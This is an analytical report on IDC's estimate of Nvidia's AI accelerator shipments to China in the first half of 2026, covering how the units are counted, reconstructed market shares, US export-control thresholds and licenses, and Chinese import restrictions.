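# Nvidia's AI accelerator shipments to China in the first half of 2026

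## What the figure of 678,000 counts

Nvidia shipped about 678,000 AI accelerators in China between January and June 2026, 44% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to a report by the market-research firm IDC. This gave Nvidia 34% of the Chinese market, still the largest share of any supplier. Reuters saw the report and wrote about it on October 13, 2026. Most of what the public knows about the report comes from that story and from articles that retold it, such as TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC did not say which Nvidia products made up the 678,000, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026).

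The missing product list matters because "accelerator" covers very different chips. IDC and Nvidia can also record the same chip at different times and under different countries.

### Accelerators, GPUs and other chips

An AI accelerator is a processor used mainly to train or run AI models. This work consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of the calculations do not depend on each other's results. An accelerator can do thousands of similar calculations at once, so it is far faster at this work than a computer's central processor, which handles a wider range of tasks but only a few at a time.

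The most familiar kind of accelerator is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating one small calculation over millions of points, and programmers later put them to other uses. Anyone can write new software for a GPU, so it can run types of model that did not exist when the chip was designed. Nvidia, AMD and some Chinese firms sell GPUs. A second kind is the ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, which designers tailor more narrowly to AI arithmetic, giving up some flexibility. A third is the FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. IDC's taxonomy for accelerated computing sorts accelerators into these three architectures, but its figures for China in 2026 have just two classes, GPUs and non-GPU accelerators.

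Huawei's Ascend chips are in the non-GPU class. The Taiwanese journalist 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, retells the Reuters story and describes GPUs as the chips most widely used for training, and non-GPU chips as chips for particular tasks, such as running a finished model. This description fits only loosely, because Huawei has trained its own large language models on Ascend chips and many GPUs are used only to run models.

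IDC defines a GPU broadly. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) describes it as a processor for rendering images, animations or video, which in a server is typically a programmable graphics card that may also do general computing. The definition sets no minimum speed, memory or price. It comes from IDC's server statistics, and the accelerator report may use a different one. If both use the same definition, a top training chip and a mid-priced workstation card installed in a server each add one to the count.

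Two such chips can perform very differently. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes, all of which the hardware must hold to run the model. When serving a single user, the hardware must read all 140 gigabytes for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and do about two operations per parameter. The reading usually limits the speed, so running a model mainly requires large, fast memory. An operator can also spread the model over several less powerful cards or choose a smaller model.

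Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Each token of training text takes about six operations per parameter, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. One accelerator sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 330 years, and 4,000 of them would need about a month. Besides the parameters, training software must store the corrections to them and running averages of those corrections. In a common setup the total is roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes, which is more than a single accelerator holds. The work is therefore split among many chips, which must constantly exchange results over very fast links. A card without such links is a poor choice for training a large model, though it may still run one well.

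IDC separates training from inference (running trained models) by software, regardless of the chip. Fernandez (2026), in the notes to IDC's AI infrastructure tracker, assigns most training to platforms for developing AI applications and most inference to the applications that run the models. The same card can be used for either, so the split can't be worked out from the total number of cards.

### IDC and its trackers

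International Data Corporation (IDC) has sold research on the computer industry for more than 60 years. Its trackers are databases that clients pay to search for competitors' revenue, unit sales and average selling prices. IDC (2025) advertises more than 60 trackers covering over 3,000 vendors. Clients receive the data as Excel files and through an online query tool. IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach 366 billion in 2025* (2025) mentions "proprietary tools and research processes" but does not describe them.

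The figure of 678,000 is a research firm's estimate, not a customs count. Nvidia does not publish unit sales by country, so the estimate cannot be compared with the company's own figures. The company had not responded to a request for comment when 凤凰网 published the story.

IDC's citation rules (IDC, 2025) require clients to state the unit of measurement and the period with every number, so that nobody mistakes a share of units for a share of revenue. Nvidia's 34% is a share of units. For China, the rules also forbid clients to name their competitors, which must appear as Company A, Company B and so on. Outsiders will therefore mostly see a ranking that names both Nvidia and Huawei when a journalist obtains a report. A tracker normally includes revenue and average prices as well as units, but the retellings of the Reuters story give only units. An average price for Nvidia's Chinese shipments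 would narrow down the product mix.

The name of the unit also varies slightly. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story from April 2026, gives IDC's figures for all of 2025 in "AI accelerator cards". A card is the board that carries a processor, its memory and its power circuits. One card usually means one accelerator, so for Nvidia the difference is probably small. But some recent designs join two pieces of silicon in one package, and counting the pieces separately would double the number for those designs.

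### From Nvidia to a Chinese data center

Nvidia designs its processors and pays other companies to make them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, produces the silicon, and contractors add memory and mount the result on a board. One could count the card as produced at this point.

Nvidia then sells the card, mostly to board makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and seldom to the company that will run models on it. Some server manufacturers, such as Dell and Lenovo, sell machines under their own brand (OEMs), while others build machines to order for large cloud companies (ODMs). Stolarski and colleagues put direct sales by ODMs at 53.9% of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia records revenue, and the card counts as sold, once control of the card passes to the direct customer.

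The server maker puts the card into a machine, often with seven other cards, tests the machine and sends it to the buyer, perhaps through a distributor. A market researcher can then count the card as shipped. It counts as installed only after the buyer mounts the server in a rack and connects it to power, cooling and a network. A shipment is therefore a unit that reaches the market during the period covered, even if Nvidia itself did not sell it to a Chinese buyer in that period.

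The same card can be counted in different periods and countries, depending on the record. Suppose contractors finish a card in November 2025. Nvidia sells it to a Taiwanese server maker on January 15, 2026, the server goes to a data center in Hangzhou in March, and the operator switches it on in August. The card would count as 2025 production, as a sale to Taiwan in Nvidia's accounts for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, as a shipment to China in the first half of 2026, and as an installation in the second half.

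Nvidia counts the sale as Taiwanese revenue because it assigns revenue to the country where its customer has its headquarters. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 states in the note *Segment Information* that the "end customer and shipping location may be different". If the server maker were Chinese, the same card in the same building would count as Chinese revenue. A Chinese company that bought cards from Nvidia for a data center in Malaysia would add to Nvidia's China revenue but not to shipments to China.

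IDC's rules for when a unit counts are in documents it sells. The contents list of its server taxonomy shows separate entries for recognizing units and revenue. Its taxonomy for personal computers distinguishes "sales in", "sales through" and "sales out", and also has an entry for the grey market. In ordinary trade usage, the three terms mean a vendor's sales to distributors, distributors' sales to dealers, and dealers' sales to users. The retellings of the Reuters story do not specify which point in the chain the accelerator count uses, or how it treats cards that arrive outside official channels.

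Under a public rule, IDC classes a server as non-accelerated if the user buys the accelerator separately and installs it. An IDC accelerator count based on server sales would therefore miss such cards, while a count based on card sales would include them.

The choice of counting point matters for the first half of 2026 because the market was not steady. In a steady market, about as many cards would be sold as shipped or installed in any half-year, but these numbers differ while cards sit in warehouses. Stolarski and colleagues report that buyers worldwide were securing components and finished systems further in advance, which they read as consistent with a build-up of inventory. Power, cooling and unfinished buildings also increasingly held back deployment.

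### Nvidia's fiscal calendar

Nvidia's quarters do not match calendar quarters. Its fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026, according to its February results (Nvidia, 2026). Its quarterly reports show that the next quarter ended on April 26 (Nvidia, *Form 10-Q*, 2026) and the one after that on July 26 (Nvidia, *Form 10-Q*, 2026).

| Nvidia's quarter | Dates | Days that fall in January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
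| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | October 27, 2025 – January 25, 2026 | 25 of 91 |
| First quarter, fiscal 2027 | January 26 – April 26, 2026 | 91 of 91 |
| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | April 27 – July 26, 2026 | 65 of 91 |

The first two quarters of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 leave out most of January and include most of July, but they cover 156 of the 181 days in IDC's period. Their sum is therefore a tolerable approximation of the half-year, unless Nvidia's sales to China were concentrated in the weeks that don't overlap.

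### A large count and almost no licensed sales

The figure of 678,000 accelerators is high compared with what Nvidia could legally sell in China. *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily story republished by 东方财富网, describes this discrepancy; its reporter saw IDC's data. The most advanced chips in Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation cannot legally enter China. The older H200 can, since the US government began to license it for named Chinese customers in February 2026, and some have arrived. But Nvidia's executives said these chips brought in less than 1% of the company's data-center revenue.

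When Nvidia reported its results for the quarter to April, it said it had assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China in its outlook. On June 29, the day before IDC's half-year ended, the Associated Press reported that Nvidia's AI chip sales in China had stalled and that Huawei had overtaken it there (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026).

By IDC's count, Nvidia was meanwhile shipping about 113,000 accelerators a month in China, more than anyone else. Both records can be right only if most of those units were not licensed advanced chips that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers in those months. They could have been cheaper cards, older stock, or chips that came in without a license. IDC's count may also be wrong. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told reporters in mid-September that Nvidia's share in China was hard to establish, but that Ascend had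 probably already passed it, based on the data Huawei could gather, 东方财富网 reports. Huawei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and IDC's figures had Nvidia still ahead by about 106,000 units.

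## The market tracker: IDC's count and the size of the decline

Reuters has seen two IDC reports on accelerators in China, and described the figures for 2025 in April 2026 and those for January to June 2026 in October. Together the stories cover three half-years, which is enough to estimate roughly how far and how fast Nvidia's shipments fell.

### The count for January to June 2026

Suppliers shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's article *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026). The table compares individual suppliers' figures with that total. The percentages come from TechNode, and the count for T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design arm, comes from 东方财富网. Entries marked "derived" were calculated from IDC's figures rather than published by IDC.

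| Supplier | Units, January–June 2026 | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 (derived) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 (derived) | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 (derived) | 3% |
| All others | about 385,000 (derived) | about 19% (derived) |
| **Total** | **2,008,000** | **100%** |
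| *of which GPUs* | 991,000 | 49% (derived) |
| *of which non-GPU accelerators* | 1,016,000 | 51% (derived) |

The derived counts for Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon could be off by about 10,000 units either way, because a published share of 5% could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%. The counts are consistent with the account of a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter who saw IDC's data and put those three companies, and the GPU maker Moore Threads, at between 50,000 and 100,000 units each.

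The "all others" group is larger than Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon combined. IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers, so the group must include Moore Threads and five more. It probably also includes the American firm AMD, which had 4% of the market in 2025 but does not appear in secondhand accounts of the October report.

Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown by chip type. GPU shipments fell 26% from a year earlier, to 991,000. Shipments of non-GPU accelerators rose almost 80%, to 1.016 million, passing GPUs for the first time in IDC's data. In November, 中金在线's *AI芯片行业：国产化率升至逾60%推理成需求主引擎* (2026) gave the same GPU count and percentage fall. All of Nvidia's data-center accelerators are GPUs, so its 34% share of the whole market means it still supplied about 68% of the GPUs.

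Radar Digital and 虎嗅网 report that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 95% of the non-GPU accelerators, which would be about 965,000 units. But the individual figures for the four companies add up to about 885,000, or 87%, and rounding can't explain the difference. Perhaps the 95% refers to something other than units, or includes another supplier. Because the mismatch appears in both outlets, it probably originated with Reuters or IDC. It doesn't affect Nvidia's count, but it is a reason to treat the smaller numbers with some caution.

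### What IDC left open

As 凤凰网 noted, IDC gave no breakdown by product, so it is unclear whether Nvidia's 34% includes the B200 and B300. The US bars the sale of both chips to China, so if IDC counted any, some of the 678,000 were unlicensed chips outside Nvidia's lawful trade. If IDC left them out, it may have looked and found none worth counting, or its method may be unable to detect them. In the second case, China may have received more Nvidia chips than IDC counted.

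IDC's public notes on other products give some idea of what its accelerator tracker may contain. In a note on China's tablet market in the second quarter of 2026, IDC offers clients further data on price bands and channel inventory, meaning unsold goods held by distributors and dealers. It attributes the fast growth in business tablet sales largely to customers buying earlier than they otherwise would have. So for tablets, at least, IDC's analysts separate what suppliers ship from what users need at the time. If the accelerator tracker has similar price bands, a subscriber could probably distinguish shipments of workstation cards from shipments of H200s.

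Every way of estimating Nvidia's unit sales has a weakness. Suppose a manufacturer ships 50,000 AI servers to Chinese customers, and an analyst assumes eight accelerators in each, for a total of 400,000. If a fifth of the servers hold only four, the true number is 360,000, and the estimate is 11% too high even though the server count was correct. An analyst who instead asks distributors and buyers depends on their willingness to answer, and a company that has obtained chips without a license has good reason not to.

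Cards that cross borders are also hard to count. If a manufacturer sells a server to a company in Singapore and somebody later moves it to China, an analyst who records servers as they leave the factory will not count it as a shipment to China. An analyst who counts purchases by Chinese companies may instead overcount, because a Chinese server maker may buy Nvidia cards and export the finished machines.

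Errors can also arise when others report IDC's figures. 金融界's *IDC数据：全球服务器市场规模2026Q2达1663亿美元，创历史新高* (2026) reports, from IDC's worldwide server figures for the second quarter of 2026, that revenue from GPU servers rose 28.1% from a year earlier, their average price rose 43.6%, and "GPU shipments" fell 10.8%. Dividing 1.281 by 1.436 gives 0.892, a fall of 10.8%, so the last number must be a count of servers, not GPUs. The number of GPUs may well have risen if the newer servers held more of them each, although the article's wording implies that it fell.

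Chinese coverage of the October report is similarly imprecise. 凤凰网 counts Nvidia's 678,000 with the measure word 颗, which Chinese speakers use for a single chip, while 东方财富网 uses 块, which suits a board. According to the summary at the top of 虎嗅网's article, T-Head and Kunlunxin together overtook Nvidia, although their combined share is 11%. The body of the article includes Huawei's 28% in the comparison, which makes the claim correct.

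Such errors distort the 44% decline only if the fraction of Nvidia's chips that IDC misses changes from one year to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that IDC counted only official channels, and that another 50,000 Nvidia accelerators reached China by other routes in the first half of 2025 and 150,000 in the first half of 2026. The real totals would then be about 1.26 million and 828,000, a fall of 34%. A shift from official to unofficial supply would make the decline look steeper than it was. Tighter export controls might well cause such a shift, though they might also cut off both routes.

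### Reconstructing the earlier half-years

IDC's 44% decline to 678,000 units implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.211 million units in the first half of 2025 (678,000 ÷ 0.56). Because the percentage is rounded, the earlier figure could be anywhere from 1.20 to 1.22 million. Shipments therefore fell by about 533,000 units between the two half-years.

The same method gives the size of the whole market in the first half of 2025. GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000, which implies about 1.339 million a year earlier. Non-GPU shipments rose almost 80% to 1.016 million, which implies about 566,000 a year earlier. The total for the first half of 2025 was therefore about 1.905 million accelerators, of which Nvidia's 1.211 million were 64%. The market grew only about 5% over the following year.

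Pan and Chen (2026) give the main numbers from IDC's earlier report in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks*, a Reuters story that Khaleej Times also carried. Suppliers shipped approximately 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped around 2.2 million of them (55%), AMD roughly 160,000 (4%) and Chinese companies 1.65 million (41%, which the headline's "nearly half" overstates). Subtracting the first half from these totals leaves about 989,000 units for Nvidia in the second half and about 2.095 million for the market.

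| Thousands of units | January–June 2025 (derived) | July–December 2025 (derived) | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,211 | 989 | 678 |
| All other suppliers | 694 | 1,106 | 1,330 (derived) |
| Whole market | 1,905 | 2,095 | 2,008 |
| Nvidia's share | 64% | 47% | 34% |

The table keeps four digits only so that the columns add up. By these figures, Nvidia's shipments fell 18% from the first half of 2025 to the second, then another 31% in the first half of 2026. The decline therefore went on for at least a year and got steeper, rather than happening all at once in the spring of 2025, when the US first required a license for the H20.

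All of this assumes that the two IDC reports count the same thing, which they may not. Pan and Chen describe the earlier report as covering the "AI accelerator server market", counted in cards, while secondhand accounts of the later one refer to data-center AI accelerators. Both terms may refer to the same database, or the later report may cover slightly different products. IDC may also have revised its 2025 figures between April and October. If so, the 44% would be calculated from the revised figure, while the 2.2 million would still be the old estimate.

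The 31% is more sensitive to this problem than the 44%. The 44% comes from one report, in which IDC presumably used one method throughout. The 31% comes from subtracting a number in one report from a number in another, so any mismatch between them ends up entirely in the estimate for the second half of 2025. If "around 2.2 million" stands for anything between 2.15 and 2.25 million, rounding alone puts the fall from the second half of 2025 between 27% and 35%. If a difference in coverage put the annual figure 10% too high or too low by the October report's standard, the range would widen to between 12% and 44%. Buyers may also order more in one half of the year than in the other. A comparison with the same months a year earlier avoids that problem.

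Still, the reconstructed series looks sensible. The other suppliers' combined shipments rise from 694,000 to 1.106 million to 1.330 million, with no sudden jump or dip in the middle figure, where a serious mismatch between the reports should show up. Huawei's shipments also rise steadily. IDC counts a little over 300,000 units in the first half of 2025 and around 812,000 in the full year, which leaves about 500,000 for the second half, followed by 572,000 in early 2026. These checks can't rule out a modest difference in coverage, but a large one is unlikely.

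### Where the lost units went

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 533,000 units while all other suppliers' shipments rose by a combined 636,000 or so, so the market grew by about 103,000. Nvidia's decline therefore came entirely from lost market share. It would have shipped about 1.28 million accelerators in the first half of 2026 if it had kept its earlier share of 64%.

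About 450,000 of the gain went to non-GPU accelerators. Huawei accounted for as much as 270,000 of that, depending on how far above 300,000 it started. The rest went to T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and smaller suppliers. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more accelerators than they had a year earlier.

The remaining 185,000 or so were GPUs from companies other than Nvidia, a gain obscured by the 26% fall in total GPU shipments. In the first half of 2025, Nvidia supplied about 1.211 million of 1.339 million GPUs, or 90%, and other companies supplied some 128,000. A year later, other companies shipped about 313,000. They include AMD as well as Chinese GPU makers, and IDC's public figures do not divide the gain between them. Nvidia's GPU shipments fell steeply while its competitors' more than doubled, so Chinese buyers did not turn away from GPUs across the board.

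The April report lets readers compare individual suppliers with their average pace in 2025. Hygon's 2025 figure is calculated from its 5% share of the Chinese companies' 1.65 million cards.

| Supplier | All of 2025 | Average half-year of 2025 (derived) | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 1,100,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 406,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head | about 265,000 | 133,000 | 133,000 |
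| Cambricon | about 116,000 | 58,000 | about 100,000 (derived) |
| Kunlunxin | about 116,000 | 58,000 | about 80,000 (derived) |
| Hygon | about 83,000 (derived) | 41,000 | about 60,000 (derived) |

Cambricon grew fastest among the companies in the table. Unlike the others, T-Head shipped almost exactly as many chips as in an average half of 2025. If its sales rose during 2025, as those of most Chinese suppliers did, it must have shipped more than 133,000 chips in the second half of that year and fewer in the first half of 2026.

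T-Head's revenue also offers a rough check on IDC's count of its chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in March 2026 that the chips were bringing in revenue on the order of ten billion yuan a year, 虎嗅网 reports. Dividing that by 266,000 chips, twice the half-year figure, gives about 38,000 yuan (some $5,600) per chip, a believable price for a mid-range accelerator. The revenue figure is too vague to confirm IDC's count, but it gives no reason to think the count is far off.

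Year on year, Nvidia's loss in units nearly matches its competitors' gain. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, however, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 311,000 units while its competitors' rose by only about 224,000, so the whole market shrank by about 4%. Because the figures are rounded, the true decline could be anywhere from 1% to 7%. Chinese suppliers apparently did not replace every Nvidia accelerator that stopped coming during those months. The gap in computing power may have been larger than the gap in units, because it takes more than one weaker chip to replace a strong one.

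Limited supply is a likely reason. Huawei's Xu Zhijun said the company was supplying as many chips as it could produce, and 虎嗅网 describes delivery times of more than a year for Chinese accelerators. If Chinese suppliers were selling everything they could make, their shipments reflect production capacity more than customer preference. In that case, some buyers who wanted Chinese chips had to wait, and others who preferred Nvidia bought what was available. IDC's unit counts don't distinguish these cases, or show how much of Nvidia's decline came from American export rules and how much from Beijing's import restrictions and pressure to buy Chinese.

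### IDC's forecast for the second half

IDC expects accelerator shipments in China to grow by 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall by 9%, according to Radar Digital. The report came out after the first half of the year had ended, so the forecast implies a bold prediction for July to December.

A 19% rise from about 4 million would bring the full-year total to about 4.76 million accelerators. Subtracting the first half's 2.008 million leaves roughly 2.75 million for the second half, 37% more than in the first half and 31% more than in the second half of 2025. IDC therefore expects year-on-year growth to rise sharply from the first half's 5%.

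The expected 9% fall in GPU shipments for 2026 would require second-half shipments to rise from a year earlier. Secondhand accounts of the April report don't include a GPU total for 2025, but shipments from Nvidia, AMD, Hygon and two Chinese GPU startups, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, add up to about 2.56 million. Smaller GPU makers would bring this to perhaps 2.6 million, so a 9% fall would be a loss of about 234,000 units over the year. Shipments had already fallen by about 348,000 in the first half alone. For the annual fall to be 9%, second-half shipments must be more than 100,000 higher than a year earlier, at nearly 1.4 million, which is about 40% above the first half of 2026.

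To supply those GPUs, Nvidia's competitors would have to ship about 700,000 if Nvidia again shipped 678,000. That is more than twice the competitors' total for the first half. If they shipped only 400,000, Nvidia would have to ship nearly a million, about as many as in the second half of 2025. Radar Digital does not report which scenario IDC had in mind, or whether IDC assumed that more licensed H200s would arrive.

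Some evidence points to growth among the Chinese suppliers. The management of Biren, a Chinese GPU maker, told a Goldman Sachs conference in May that Chinese cloud companies were open to testing new domestic GPUs because they could not get enough computing power, 东方财富网 reports. Tencent executives said in early June that the company would bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of the year, for its own needs and for customers. Huawei's new inference chip, the 950PR, was already on sale by October, but the company expected to supply large systems built on the training version, the 950DT, in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei's chips count as non-GPU accelerators, so they could contribute to the 19% rise in the total but not to the recovery in GPUs.

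## The rules and licenses: which Nvidia products could be shipped

In the first half of 2026, an Nvidia accelerator could lawfully reach a Chinese data center only if it met both US export rules and China's rules on which chips could enter and who could buy them. US rules barred the B200 and B300. The US licensed the H20 and H200, but China then kept almost all of them out. The remaining options were cheaper cards, which needed no US license but sometimes met resistance from Chinese officials.

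### How the US decides which chips need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, judges chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation, gives the example of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is a TPP of 4,800, the same as 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation excludes advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros.

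The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. It stops exporters from getting around the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips. The thresholds date from October 2023 and appear in entry 3A090 of the department's control list.

| Intended use of the chip | TPP and density | Needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with density of at least 5.92 | License |
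| Data centers | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | License, or advance notice to BIS |
| Data centers | Anything lower | Neither |
| Other uses, such as gaming | TPP of 4,800 or more | License, or advance notice to BIS |
| Other uses, such as gaming | TPP below 4,800 | Neither |

Two of Nvidia's older inference cards, the L4 and the L20, have almost the same TPP, about 1,940 and 1,910 by Nvidia's specifications, but only the L4 needs a license because its density is higher. The L4 uses a chip of about 294 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.6. The L20 uses a chip of about 609 square millimeters with much of its capacity switched off, so its density is 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. The L20 needs no license even though it has twice the L4's memory.

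Nvidia designed the H20 in the same way. Its TPP is about 2,370, or about 15% of the H200's, and its density is 2.9, which put it just below the 2023 thresholds. But those thresholds didn't cover memory, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes of it, which the chip can read at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. This fast memory made the H20 much more useful for inference than you would expect from its TPP.

### The H20 license requirement and its reversal

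The US government closed this gap on April 9, 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) disclosed the order in a securities filing. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's comparable MI308.

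Nvidia's filing gives no figures for the new limits. Its wording could mean that a chip needs a license only if its memory bandwidth reaches the H20's 4,000 gigabytes a second, but Reuters reported in August 2025 that the limit was 1,400. Nvidia's later designs for China support the lower figure. The RTX Pro 6000D reportedly has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, and the RTX 5090D V2 gaming card has 1,344.

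The US government reversed course and began reviewing H20 license applications in late July 2025, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). By the end of August it had approved some customers, but Nvidia had not yet shipped anything to them. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, though Nvidia said they had not published a regulation requiring this.

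Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from these licenses by its November 2025 report, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the filing. The H20 was licensable throughout the first half of 2026, but Nvidia could not sell its inventory because the Chinese government restricted purchases.

### The decision to allow the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 and 141 gigabytes of memory, and its fast links make it suitable for training large models.

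BIS carried out the decision through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Under the rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The H200 is below both limits but still needs a license, because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for requiring one. BIS presumes it will deny applications for chips above either limit. The B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

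An exporter seeking case-by-case review must meet these main conditions:

- The product is already on sale in the United States, and the exports will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in total TPP since its launch, do not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
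- The chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses, and barred parties will not get remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers and describes its physical security. The exporter lists any remote users based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, it does not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
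- An independent American laboratory tests every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.

Some of these conditions affect how many chips Nvidia can ship. The cap could still allow large exports. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the cap would allow up to 500,000 for China. The promise not to delay American orders may be harder to keep, because Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through fiscal 2028. The requirement that a product already be on sale in the United States would also exclude a chip made only for China, such as the H20. But the H20 became subject to licensing through a separate order to Nvidia, so the new rule may not govern it.

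The easier review covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries, Covington (2026) notes. BIS also presumes denial for sales to data centers outside China whose owners are headquartered in China. Nvidia's suppliers make most of its chips in Taiwan, so H200s bound for China have to pass through the United States first.

### Inspection and the 25% tariff

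This detour exposes the chips to an import tariff. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips from the following day. The proclamation defines them by two narrow ranges:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| First range | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
| Second range | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |

The H200, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s, falls into the first range, AMD's MI325X falls into the second, and the H20 falls into neither. The duty does not apply to chips for American data centers, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

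Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export. The proclamation rules out such refunds, so an H200 that enters the US only for testing still incurs the full 25%. The tariff raises roughly the payment Trump had announced in December without directly taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids. Nvidia said in its filing for the quarter to July that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

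The H200 licenses that followed in February 2026 covered only small amounts, according to Nvidia (2026). Licensed H200s had produced no revenue when the company completed its report for the quarter to April. The report mentions a board decision of May 18, so it was completed no earlier than that. Some licensed H200s had shipped by July 26. They could therefore have added to IDC's count only in about the last six weeks of the half-year, if at all.

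### Chinese restrictions

The Chinese restrictions are harder to document than the published US rules because Chinese officials have often given companies instructions privately. Bloomberg, the Financial Times and Reuters reported most of these instructions, citing unnamed people. Their reports agree with Nvidia's filings on the main point, that the Chinese government restricted sales of both the H20 and the H200.

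| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2025 | China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summons Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20 | Official notice |
| August 2025 | Officials urge companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work | Press (Bloomberg) |
| September 15, 2025 | The antitrust regulator publishes a preliminary finding against Nvidia | Official notice |
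| September 2025 | The Cyberspace Administration tells large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Press (Financial Times) |
| October 2025 | Customs officers tighten checks on Nvidia chips at major ports | Press (Financial Times) |
| November 2025 | Officials bar foreign AI chips from new data centers that receive state money | Press (Reuters) |
| Mid-January 2026 | Customs authorities tell agents that the H200 may not enter | Press (Reuters) |
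| Late January 2026 | The government approves a first batch of H200 imports | Press (Reuters) |
| May 2026 | Nvidia still does not know whether China will admit any H200s | Company filing |
| By July 26, 2026 | Nvidia has shipped a fraction of the H200s that its US licenses allow | Company filing |
| September 2026 | The industry ministry publishes a plan that favors domestic chips | Official plan |

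The reports from January seem to contradict each other, possibly because officials went from a general refusal to approving a few buyers. Approval did not quickly lead to deliveries. Nvidia's statement in May is better evidence of what had happened, because Nvidia knows whether it has been paid.

The order against the RTX Pro 6000D matters most for the 678,000 figure. The Financial Times reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these cards before the regulator intervened. Nvidia had designed the card to need no US license, so a strict and lasting order would have removed one of its few remaining ways to sell to Chinese data centers. But no published Chinese law bans the card, and the Financial Times named only large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba as recipients of the order, so smaller buyers may not have received it.

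The November order covered state-funded projects. According to Reuters, those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The order did not cover privately funded data centers, although their owners were subject to the other pressures.

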